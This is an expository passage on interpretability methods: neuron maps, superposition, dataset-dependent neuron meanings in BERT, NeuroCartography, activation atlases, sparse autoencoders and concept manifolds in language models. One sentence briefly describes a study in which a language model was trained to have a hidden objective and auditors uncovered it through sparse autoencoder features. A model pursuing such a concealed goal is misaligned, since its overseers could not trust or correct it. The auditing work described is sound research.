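Each neuron's mean is 1. From the point (1, 1), the three classes lie in directions 120° apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. Neural collapse also produces this arrangement for three classes.

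The classes are perfectly separable. If the next layer subtracts the means and takes the dot product of the result with each class's direction, the correct class scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. An activation projection would show three tight clusters. Each pair of clusters is 1.73 apart in the layer.

The neuron map has only two points, which are at distance 1 because the neurons are uncorrelated. Neuron 1 is high only for A, so one test on it separates A from the rest. Neuron 2 is highest for B and lowest for C, so one test on it separates either class from the rest. Trees that always find the best test therefore give neuron 1 the whole score for A, and neuron 2 the whole score for both B and C. Neuron 2 can show the hue of only one of its two classes, so the other class is missing from the map. An analyst who took the missing hue as a sign of poor classification would be wrong.

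Rotating the triangle by 45° changes which class is missing.

| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| B | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| C | 1.26 | 0.03 |

The distances between classes are the same as before, and both neurons are now most active for A. Either neuron can separate A with one test, so each scores 0.5 for A. But only neuron 1 singles out B (by its low activation), and only neuron 2 singles out C, so neuron 1 gets the hue for B and neuron 2 gets the hue for C. A has no colour, even though it activates both neurons most strongly.

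The same limit applies to any layer with fewer neurons than classes. A map of 512 neurons in a network for 1,000 classes leaves out at least 488 classes, however well the network recognises them. The activation projection is a useful check. If a class forms a clear cluster there but has no hue on the neuron map, the neurons probably encode it jointly.

Classes are easier to pack this way than other features because an image belongs to only one class. If A and B were properties that could occur together, the sum of their directions would point opposite to C, and A and B would each be read at half strength. If all three occurred together, their directions would cancel out.

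### Concepts without a label

Even a neuron with one clear meaning gets a misleading colour if that meaning is not a class. For example, if a neuron fires for dark digits in SVHN and half the images of every digit are dark, its activation provides no information about the digit. Its ten scores and its hue then reflect only chance and its use in combination with other neurons.

Concepts shared by several classes cause a different error. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals and four are vehicles. Suppose a neuron fires for every animal and for no vehicle. Knowing whether it fires removes 0.079 bits of uncertainty about whether an image shows a cat, or any other given animal, but 0.144 bits about whether it shows a truck, because only four classes remain possible when the neuron is silent, compared with six when it fires. If the scores follow this information, the map colors the animal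 neuron with the hue of a vehicle class.

An analyst who suspects such a concept can label the images for it and recolour the map, for example by dark and light or by animal and vehicle. The map doesn't help the analyst choose labels, because its scores only compare neurons on distinctions that have already been labelled. Rauber and colleagues found the split between dark and light digits in the image projection, without needing labels for it.

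### Meanings that change with the dataset

The usual way to find a neuron's meaning without labels is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that this can mislead, because the apparent meaning may change with the dataset. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number in its final layer as a neuron. In text from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object such as a document or a business card.

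To measure how common this is, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they depended on the dataset, and a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

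Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction in one dataset therefore tend to be near each other and have something in common, but the farthest sentences in another dataset form a different group. Outliers made this worse. The most distant 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset, though the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

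Some meanings were global, but most of those visible in one dataset were local to it. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within any one dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would pass in a single dataset and practically none in all four.

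A result about random directions seems even more damaging to neuron maps, but it need not hold for the hidden layers that Rauber and colleagues mapped. When the researchers replaced neurons with random mixtures of all 768 numbers, both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets, so the neurons looked no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. However, Elhage and colleagues class this part of a language model among those whose axes have no special status, because no function acts on each number separately.

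The dependence on the dataset is harder to dismiss, because a neuron map uses a sample from a single dataset. A simple test would be to resize MNIST digits and run them through the SVHN network. MNIST digits are light strokes on a dark background, and neuron 460 responds to dark 3s, so it would probably stay inactive for nearly all the MNIST 3s and could get another hue. It should become active again if the brightness of the digits were inverted. A label that stays the same after such a change of dataset is much better evidence about the neuron than a label from one sample.

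### Grouping neurons by what they detect

NeuroCartography, an interactive system from 2021, replaces the given classes with concepts, each detected by a group of neurons. Its developers applied it to InceptionV1 and 1.2 million ImageNet images. For each neuron, the system lists the 200 images that activate it most. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either list.

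Comparing every pair would take too long, so the system uses random hashing, which puts neurons with similar lists in the same bucket. Two neurons with similarity $s$ share at least one bucket with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With the developers' settings for this stage, $r = 3$ and $b = 2000$, two neurons that share only 36 of their 200 images have an 86% chance of falling into the same preliminary group. These loose groups mix concepts that merely occur together, such as cars and roads. The system therefore also compares where in an image two neurons respond. A car neuron and a road neuron respond to the same photographs but at different places, so this comparison separates them.

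The system also draws a neuron projection where distance means something different than in the founding study. It gives each neuron a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that neurons that share a top image become similar and randomly paired neurons become dissimilar. UMAP then reduces the lists to two dimensions. A neuron for dog faces and one for dog tails can therefore lie close together even though they detect different things.

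On this map, neurons that respond to watermarks were far from all others. The developers explain that watermarks appear on pictures of every kind, so these neurons fire together but not consistently with neurons for any particular object. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so a discriminative neuron map would have given such a neuron the hue of whichever class happened to include many watermarked pictures.

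The developers report that people in a large-scale evaluation found the groups coherent, but someone still has to name each group by hand. The top 200 images are also less than 0.02% of the dataset, so it remains unclear what a neuron's weaker responses mean. The system treats each neuron as a single unit, so, as the developers acknowledge, it cannot split the neuron for cats and car fronts and place each part with similar neurons.

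### Activation atlases

An activation atlas maps combinations of neurons instead. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each image. They arranged these activations with UMAP, laid a grid over the result and averaged the activations in each cell. They then generated an image for each cell by adjusting it step by step until it produced activations similar to the cell's average.

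The atlas is an activation projection that shows pictures of what the activations represent instead of coloured dots. An atlas of the two-neuron layer above would show three regions, one per class, because each class is a different combination of the same two activations. The atlas therefore avoids the limit of one hue per neuron.

An activation atlas can also show concepts that are not classes. Few ImageNet classes are about people, but many of the photographs contain them, and the atlas of a middle layer of InceptionV1 had a region of people. Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports, which they estimated from how quickly the output for a class rises with the activations. The labels in the region of people included "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Like the hues of a neuron map, these labels can only represent classes, so only the pictures show the people.

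The researchers then used an atlas to predict errors. Comparing the activations that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark", they found a detector on the shark side that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Ten such patches, tested on 1,000 images each, produced the intended class in about two out of five cases. This evidence is stronger than the picture alone, because the researchers predicted a change in the output and then produced it. However, they had chosen promising patches, and they stress that not every comparison of two classes reveals one.

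An atlas also has drawbacks. Its averaging hides which neurons make up a combination, so it cannot replace a neuron map. It shows only combinations that occur in the sampled images, and a coarse grid can hide a small group inside an average. Atlases also have no common layout, so a reader learns little from comparing those of two similar networks. Carter and colleagues add that UMAP and t-SNE can give different results, a form of the distortion that affects every activation projection.

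### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the mixed activations. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one. With $x$ for the activations of a layer, it computes

$$z = \max(0,\; xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

and training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The list $z$ is usually much longer than $x$, and each of its entries is the strength of one candidate feature. The matching row of $D$ is that feature's direction. The first term of the loss measures the error in rebuilding the activations, and $R(z)$ penalizes the number or strength of active features. Training produces a dictionary of directions, and the autoencoder uses only a few of them for any one input.

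The layer with two neurons and three classes shows why this helps. If we subtract the mean from each activation and use the three class directions for both $W$ and $D$, an image of class A gives the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5. These become 1, 0 and 0, and the direction for A rebuilds the original activations exactly. A map of these three features, with the founding study's distance and scores, would have three points, one in each class's colour.

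Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) note in *The Geometry of Concepts*, summarising earlier work, that features from sparse autoencoders tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. One team succeeded quickly by examining which features became active when they prompted the model to show worrying behaviour, then looking at training examples that activated the same features.

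However, the researcher chooses the number of features. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that many features are combinations of simpler ones. The number of points on a feature map therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice, whereas a given network has a fixed number of neurons.

### Maps of features

Earlier researchers had drawn UMAP projections of such features and noticed neighbourhoods of related ones. Li and colleagues set out to test this impression on about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. They ran 50,000 documents through it and counted how often two features were active within the same block of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). From the four possible counts, with $m_{11}$ for blocks that activate both features and $m_{00}$ for blocks that activate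 neither, they computed the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

This is the Pearson correlation of two on-or-off quantities, so it is closely related to the measure behind the founding study's neuron projection. Li and colleagues used it only to divide the features into groups, and they made the layout by applying t-SNE to the features' directions. With two groups, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for English text, and each group occupied its own part of the picture. With three groups, the English features split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

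They also tested whether position and group agree more than chance would predict, which nobody has done for the hues of a neuron map. Groups based on co-occurrence matched groups based on direction 954 standard deviations better than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the match is, because with 16,000 features even a weak match is many standard deviations from chance. We should also expect some match, since features with similar directions tend to respond to similar activations. Features from an untrained language model would be a stricter baseline.

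Li and colleagues themselves ask whether single features are the most natural unit, given that whole groups of them can be interpreted too.

### Concepts that form curves

The strongest recent criticism concerns concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, for years, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie on curves or curved surfaces. The activations for days form a loop. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

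They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer. All five types divided each curve among many overlapping features that respond to parts of it, although in principle a few features could describe a whole curve, as two coordinates describe any point on a circle. For example, some of the features for years responded to a particular last digit, and others followed the decade. The autoencoders still rebuilt the activations well, which shows that a small reconstruction error does not guarantee meaningful features.

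Maps that place points by correlation can therefore fail to group related features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature per day of the week, each active on 0.1% of tokens and never together with another. The correlation between any two is −0.001, which puts them 0.999 apart under the founding study's formula. Unrelated features are 1 apart, so the map would not group the days. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar failure in real features. They took the three main features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Neither Pearson correlation nor the angle between directions recovered the three groups.

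Two measures did better. One is the probability that a feature is active given that another is. The other comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. With $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not, the model describes the probability of a pattern of active features as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the others. In 500 million tokens, two unrelated features as rare as the invented ones would coincide about 500 times by chance, but features for two days of the week would never coincide. The model therefore gives such a pair a strong negative link, although their correlation is almost zero, and it uses strong links of either sign as evidence that features belong together.

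The test covered only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the links. They also suggest that curves explain two known problems with sparse autoencoders. Retraining one may yield different features because many sets of features can cover the same curve, and changing a single feature may have erratic effects because it pushes the activations off the curve. This explanation is plausible for years and colours, but it would not explain unstable features for concepts without a continuous range.

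An analyst could compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features on Rauber and colleagues' SVHN layer, which has a manageable 512 activations. The analyst could train autoencoders of several sizes, draw the discriminative map once with neurons and once with features, and check whether "dark 3" appears as one feature in every autoencoder. The feature map could separate meanings that share a neuron. Its hues would still come from the ten digits and its features from the training images, so the analyst would need other labels and a second dataset to test them. To show that the network uses a feature, the analyst would again need ablation, this time removing the feature's direction from the activations.
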